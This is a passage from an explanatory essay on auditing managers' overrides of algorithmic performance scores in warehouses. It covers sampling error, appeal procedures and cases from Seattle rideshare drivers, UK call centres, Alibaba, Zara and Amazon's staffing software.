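$$156 \times \frac{10}{50} \approx 31 \qquad\qquad 444 \times \frac{6}{50} \approx 53$$

The estimates suggest that managers err mainly by being too strict, although the raw counts of ten and six suggest leniency. The two differ because there are almost three times as many upheld flags as overrides, and each error found among the upheld flags represents more cases.

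Neither conclusion is reliable. The intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions, show how far the estimates could be off because of chance in drawing the sample. There could be 50 unsupported overrides and 30 missed ones, or 20 unsupported and 100 missed. The difference between the two totals could be anywhere from 13 more unsupported overrides to 76 more missed ones, so we cannot tell from the sample which error is more common.

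A larger sample would help, particularly of upheld flags, which cause most of the uncertainty. If the error rates stayed the same, the auditor would need to review about 150 upheld flags and 65 overrides before the gap between the estimates exceeded its margin of error. At 15 minutes a case, that would take one reviewer about 54 hours, up from 25 hours for the original 100 cases. Having two reviewers check each case would double both figures.

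The smaller sample is still useful for some questions. It supports 80% of the overrides, with an interval of 67% to 89%. The whole interval is well above 50%, the break-even share when undeserved warnings and undeserved reprieves are equally harmful. The result is less clear if an undeserved reprieve is twice as harmful, because the break-even share is then 67%, the bottom of the interval.

If one type of error is much worse than the other, the sample can also show which does more total harm. Suppose an undeserved warning, caused by a missed override, does three times as much harm as an undeserved reprieve, caused by an unsupported override. Even with only 25 missed overrides and as many as 52 unsupported ones, the missed ones do more harm, because 25 × 3 is 75.

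The managers also did much better than chance. The 125 supported overrides and the 53 wrong flags they missed add up to about 178 wrong flags, or 30% of the log. If the managers had picked 156 flags to override at random, about 46 of those overrides would have been right.

All these figures depend on the reviewers. If they mistakenly reject 5% of sound flags but catch every wrong one, the true error rate among upheld flags is lower than the 12% they report:

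$$\frac{0.12 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 7.4\%$$

That is 33 missed overrides instead of 53. The rarer real errors are, the more reviewers' own mistakes distort the count, which is another reason to use two people.

Reviewers also need to be able to answer "cannot tell", since somebody may have deleted the scans or forgotten the week. If they give that answer for five of the 50 upheld flags, those five represent about 44 flags in the log, so the number of missed overrides could be anywhere from 53 to 98, before allowing for sampling error. Counting all five as correct decisions would reward managers who keep poor records.

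Reviewers may also be stricter in an audit than they would be with a worker's job at stake. On one exam paper in Ofqual's experiment, examiners lowered 38% of marks, whereas the real reviews of the same work had lowered 23%. Ofqual suggested that examiners might be reluctant to take marks from a real candidate. An employer should withdraw any warning that reviewers find to be wrong, and telling reviewers that it will do so could reduce this difference.

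### Judging an excusing override

A blind review of the scan log cannot test an excusing override, because the score is not in dispute.

A worker's later output can't show whether an override was right either. If a manager suspends warnings for three weeks after a warehouse picker's mother dies, the picker's speed in the fourth week does not prove whether she deserved the suspension, because recovery depends on her health, her family and luck. If the employer judged overrides by later output, managers would learn to excuse people who recover quickly and refuse those with long-lasting troubles, such as a man whose father takes a year to die.

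Angelova and colleagues note the same limit in their own method, which works for bail because the law gives judges one measurable aim. They warn that it is difficult to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may pursue several aims and the algorithm predicts only some of them. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, similarly notes that discretion can do harm, particularly where people think good decisions depend mostly on accurate prediction.

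In sentencing, an auditor who checks only whether overrides predicted reoffending correctly could miss unlawful ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. A judge may have a lawful reason to be lenient with a young defendant, but race is not a lawful reason to depart from the advice. The auditor cannot tell from later offending whether a departure was based on age or race, because either kind could turn out well or badly.

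The auditor should compare overrides that excuse a picker with the employer's stated rules. He should check whether the picker's circumstances came within the rule, whether she gave the required evidence, whether the length of the excuse matched the published allowance, and whether it ended on time. Unemployment insurance investigators similarly judge each claim against the state's law and written policy. They have separate codes for payments that seem wrong but that some other rule makes "technically proper". An employer could use such a category for decisions that followed the rule but seem unfair, and send them to whoever writes the rules without counting them against the manager.

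Recording the facts separately from the judgement lets an auditor see whether two reviewers disagree because they believed different things about the picker or because they read the rule differently. "Her mother died on 5 March" is a fact, while "she should have three weeks without warnings" applies a rule to it. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the common assumption in machine learning that labels recording only facts are enough to train software to make judgements about people.

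Refused requests belong in the same comparison. If two pickers each lost a parent and one got a three-week override while the other got none, at least one decision needs explaining, even if each looks reasonable alone. The auditor can also give ten managers the same invented cases. If their answers for one bereavement range from no override to four weeks, the rule is too vague, and blaming individual managers will not fix it.

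Excusing overrides are usually too few to sample. If 36 of the log's 156 overrides were excusing, a random sample of 50 would include only about 12 of them, so the auditor might as well read all 36, together with the refusals. These files contain the most private details, so one trusted reader, perhaps the personnel officer's counterpart at another site, is better than a committee.

Checking for consistency won't catch a bad rule that managers apply consistently. If the allowance covers the death of a parent but not of a grandparent who raised the worker, every refusal in the grandparent's case will pass the audit. The auditor can report how often managers refused these requests, but somebody else has to decide whether the rule is fair.

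## Appeals, and changing the metric itself

An auditor who samples 50 upheld flags and finds six wrong warnings can get those six withdrawn. If the sample is typical, about 47 more wrong warnings remain in the year's log. The auditor doesn't know which they are, but the pickers who received them often do. An appeal lets a picker point out a wrong flag that no manager questioned, and she may have evidence that isn't in any file, such as the name of the recruit she trained.

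A worker can also dispute the rule itself. For example, someone raised by his grandmother can argue that an allowance for the death of a parent should cover her death too.

### A workable procedure

A picker cannot dispute a score of 82% without knowing what went into it. The warning should come with her scan log, her hours and time codes for the week, the expected rate, any recorded scanner faults and a note of what the manager checked. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies also publish a plain-language register of the algorithms they use to manage workers, showing where each input comes from and how much it matters. A picker could then find out, before she receives a warning, that training counts as picking time.

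Both sides need a deadline. The picker could have ten working days from when she receives the data, which would give her time to find witnesses while they still remember the week. The employer could have another ten to answer. The warning should not count while the appeal is pending, because under escalating penalties like Amazon's, a second flag could otherwise bring a final warning while the first is still in dispute.

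The person who decides the appeal should not be the manager who made the original decision or anyone who reports to that manager. A personnel officer from another site would be suitable, if the officer can cancel the warning without anyone else's approval.

The person who decides an appeal should state in writing what they think happened, what evidence they relied on and which rule they applied. A picker who loses can then see whether anyone checked the repair log. Reasons also matter when she wins, because whatever made her score wrong has probably made other scores wrong, and the employer should correct those too.

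Drivers for Amazon Flex, the company's app-based delivery service, had ten days to appeal a termination, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the newsletter The Batch. Drivers and anonymous sources said that replies seemed automated and that appeals rarely succeeded. A driver who lost could pay $200 for arbitration. Amazon said that human managers reviewed drivers flagged for poor performance and that an algorithm did not make the final decision.

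### What the success rate means

The share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose 53 of the warehouse's 444 upheld flags are wrong, as the audit estimated, and the person hearing appeals always decides correctly.

| | Appealing is hard | Appealing is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags appealed | 21 of 53 | 42 of 53 |
| Sound flags appealed | 20 of 391 | 156 of 391 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 21% |

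When appealing is hard, few people appeal without a strong case, and about half of those who appeal win. If the employer then shortens the form and sends everyone their data, the success rate drops to 21%. The procedure now corrects twice as many wrong warnings, although the lower success rate may look like the result of too many weak appeals. Neither success rate is close to 12%, the share of upheld flags that are actually wrong.

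A low success rate could also mean that the decider rejects nearly every appeal. The employer can check by sending a sample of rejected appeals to the auditor's blind reviewers. It can also compare the number of warnings withdrawn on appeal with the audit's rough estimate of how many warnings were wrong.

### Drivers who appealed in Seattle

The most detailed published outcomes come from Seattle, where a 2021 ordinance let Uber and Lyft drivers challenge deactivation, the loss of access to the app. The city provided $5 million for a resolution centre to advise and represent drivers, and chose the Teamsters-affiliated Drivers Union to run it (Beekman, 2021, *The Seattle Times*). In *Deactivation with and without Representation*, Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) analysed about 1,400 of the centre's cases from July 2021 to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16.

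About 80% of the drivers whom the union helped got their accounts back, according to Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. More than half of the cases concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned document where the company wanted the original. Suspending a driver until he renews his licence may be correct, so the 80% figure is not the companies' error rate. Other cases did involve mistakes, such as a false finding in an automated background check. Lyft objected that the study looked only at the centre's cases and ignored the other ways in which drivers could ask for a review.

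The delay in reinstating drivers is harder to excuse. Drivers who got back on the app had waited a median of 111 days, and 87% of those surveyed relied on the income for basic needs. Anwar Abdella lost his Uber account in September 2022 after drunk passengers attacked him. The police soon dropped the case, finding that he was not at fault, but Uber did not restore his account until August 2023. An employer can prevent most of this harm by letting people keep working until it decides the appeal, unless that would endanger somebody.

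The companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that drivers of colour were losing their accounts over resolvable problems more often. A warehouse can make the same comparison between groups of workers. If one group wins more of its appeals than another, managers may be upholding weaker flags against that group, unless its members appeal only when they are sure of winning.

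Washington State has since replaced the city's scheme. An Uber driver who loses access for three days or more can appeal, and both sides try to settle within 30 days. If they fail, Uber must show just cause in a formal process with third-party dispute resolution. *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, describes these rules. The department's guide, *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, lists an exclusion for cases related to an allegation of assault, which might have shut out Abdella if his passengers had accused him of attacking them.

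### Call-centre workers scored by AI

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers at UK call centres in November 2025 and published their findings in October 2026. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically included software that scores the sentiment of each call. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said the scores could change an agent's variable pay by up to 40%.

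At some of the centres, agents can ask a manager to review a poorly scored call, but at others such a review is hard to get. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct mistakes.

This finding comes from the interviews, not the survey of 700 workers, and the researchers give no figure for the difference. It is also a correlation, and the better mood could instead come from clearer explanations of scoring or a stronger union at companies that let agents challenge their scores. Managers' power to correct scores and workers' right to challenge them tended to go together, so the interviews cannot separate their effects. The interviews also do not show that corrected scores were more accurate, since workers may feel better for having an appeal process even if it seldom changes a score.

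Appealing the score of a single call can do little for an agent's average. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can score all of them. If an agent takes 800 calls a month and a manager raises one score from 40 to 70, her monthly average rises by less than 0.04 points. If the software marks down her accent, as some of the representatives feared, she would have to appeal hundreds of scores, and only a change to the software would help her.

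### From 40 overrides to a rule

If 40 of the warehouse's 156 overrides have the reason code "training a colleague", managers are repeatedly making the same correction, which suggests that the score should account for training.

Before changing the score, the employer should read the 40 entries. If they involve many managers and pickers on both shifts, and the rota confirms most of the sessions, the score has a real gap. If 30 of them come from one manager and his four favourite pickers, a new rule would make his favouritism official policy.

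The employer should then look for training that led to no override. Suppose the training records show 260 occasions on which a picker spent part of a week with a recruit:

| Result that week | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Flagged, and a manager overrode the flag | 40 |
| Flagged, and a manager enforced the warning | 30 |
| Not flagged, but with too low a score | 190 |

The overrides corrected only 15% of the affected scores, whereas a time code for training corrects all of them, including those of pickers who never asked for an override. When a picker starts training a recruit, the software stops counting her hours as picking time and leaves out any units she scans until the session ends.

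The employer can test the code by using it to recalculate last year's scores. Where the result differs from a manager's decision, somebody should find out why. Perhaps managers removed a whole shift for a session that lasted an hour. The employer should also withdraw any of the 30 warnings for which the corrected score clears the threshold.

The change may raise the target for everyone else. If the company bases its expected rate of 100 units an hour on average speed, and pickers spent 2% of their logged hours training others without picking anything, the average will rise to about 102 once the company excludes those hours. A picker who never trains anyone would then face a higher target for the same work. The company can hold the target at 100 or explain the increase before it takes effect.

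A rule works when the same cause recurs, records can confirm it and the same correction suits every case. The number of overrides matters less than how much work the repair takes. Five overrides may be enough to justify a repair if the cause is a label that scanners can't read, because somebody can replace it that afternoon. A bereavement needs a published allowance and a person to apply it, while a freak accident needs only an override.

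If managers set aside nearly every flag of a certain kind, the employer should ask whether it wants that warning. A former Amazon manager quoted by Fortune (2022) described something similar, saying managers joked that write-ups didn't matter because "we knew HR was gonna exempt it". The company was short of workers at the time, so the exemptions may have reflected a need for staff rather than a faulty rule. But a manager who wants to get rid of someone can still use a rule that everybody ignores.

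### Gaming the training code

Once the metric excludes training time, people have a reason to claim it. The simplest trick would be to log ordinary picking as training, so that the units still count but the hours don't.

Leaving out the units scanned during a session prevents this. If she works steadily at 82 units an hour and falsely logs two hours as training, she loses 164 units along with the hours and still scores 82%. She gains only if she picked little or nothing during that time, so false training time is mainly a way to hide idle time. For example, if she spent two hours chatting and picked all 3,280 units in the other 38, the false code raises her score to 86.3%.

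The recruit is the best check on a picker's claimed training time. The software can require both the picker and the recruit to log each session, and can reject a session that overlaps with another trainer's. An auditor can also look for pickers whose training time is repeatedly just enough to lift them over 85%.

Managers may also misuse the code. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that during a dispute over staffing software, Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some warehouses had hidden hours by editing time records. To protect a friend, a manager could log training that never happened. He could also leave out real training if head office judges him on his team's picking hours. The employer should therefore investigate unusually high and low training totals.

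### Packers who chose bigger boxes

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sometimes a packer had information the software lacked and had a better solution. At other times the instructions were too fiddly to follow exactly, or the packer didn't want to follow them.

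The researchers trained a model to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to make packers obey the original ones. In a field experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new software, packers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted packages under the old software and 23.8% under the new. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. The remaining switches suggest that the software had anticipated only some of the packers' objections.

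If managers' overrides are unfair, an employer should not copy the method by training software to predict which flags they will override and then suppressing those flags. Software trained on the warehouse's log could learn to favor group A, as the managers did. Suppressing the flags would also eliminate the override records that revealed the gap. The employer should instead use overrides to find out what the score misses, and base the new rule on evidence such as training records.

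### Zara's price recommendations

Overrides can also recur because managers are wrong. The fashion retailer Zara built software to recommend the clearance prices that would bring in the most revenue, and let managers overrule it. In a 2008 pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that during the winter 2010 sales, managers of Zara's own stores followed only 61% of the recommendations and franchise managers only 46.4%.

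Before the software arrived, managers had cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to be left over at the end of the sales, and many kept doing so. The software's median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. Their pay rose with revenue, so they had no financial reason to ignore the software's advice. They seem to have been watching the wrong number, since their weekly reports showed stock and sales, but the best price can leave some stock unsold.

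In 2011 Zara began showing managers their revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This feedback had no significant effect on overrides. A year later Zara added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers'. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by 4.7 among the most compliant quarter. Some of that convergence might have happened anyway, since people with extreme results in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

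Zara made each change in every country at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The comparison group also saw the new figures, and its managers had helped to design the screen. Still, the timing suggests that a number becomes useful feedback only when people have something to compare it with.

Shift managers could get feedback on their overrides in the same way. A manager who learns that reviewers supported eight of their 12 overrides can interpret that result better if they also see the site average, such as 80%. The employer should report accuracy rather than the number of overrides, because managers shown a count may simply approve more warnings. If blind reviewers support most overrides with a given reason code, the employer should change the metric, and if they reject most of them, the managers need better information.

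### Amazon and its staffing software

In July 2026 Business Insider reported that some Amazon warehouse managers were overriding or switching off software that decides where employees work. It had seen internal documents and Slack messages. Other accounts, such as BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, retell that report without adding independent evidence.

The main tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing every few minutes and suggests moving people from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The documents projected savings of nearly seven million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). Managers complained that it overreacted to brief dips in volume and took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man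 was better at certain work than a small woman of 67. Another wrote that the company should turn the system off at once and he would explain later, and a product manager suspended enforcement within minutes.

According to IT之家, Amazon's documents gave two reasons for making managers comply: manual changes and old habits undermined even the best model, so recommendations alone were not enough, and without enforcement the company could not measure the algorithm's accuracy. One document called "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026. Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong, because it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites and managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said that some of the material came from an early planning document.

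The argument about measurement has some merit, because nobody learns what the plan would have achieved if managers keep changing it. But if Amazon enforced the plan everywhere, it would have no current alternative to compare it with. It could learn more by enforcing the plan only on randomly chosen shifts. Amazon listed fewer manual interventions among its measures of success for 2026, but the number of interventions would fall whether the software improved or managers lost the power to intervene.

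Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a randomised test of this kind at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Managers chose the case lists for some analysts, and an algorithm chose them for others. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers randomised separately, raised that share by about four points. The result may not carry over to warehouses, but it counts against assuming that managers' discretion only hurts performance.

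Amazon had tried near-compulsory use before. BloombergQuint reported that in spring 2019 executives told managers at a warehouse called BFI4 to rely on an earlier staffing program and override it only if they saw something go wrong. The warehouse's shipping head at the time recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He thought his team would have done better than the software.

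A failed staffing experiment mostly results in some late parcels, but a failed experiment with performance scores would result in undeserved warnings or job losses for workers. Acting on an untested metric is also unnecessary, because a score describes a week that has already happened. An employer can run a new metric in the background for a few months, have reviewers check the flags it would have raised, and learn how often it is wrong without issuing any warnings.
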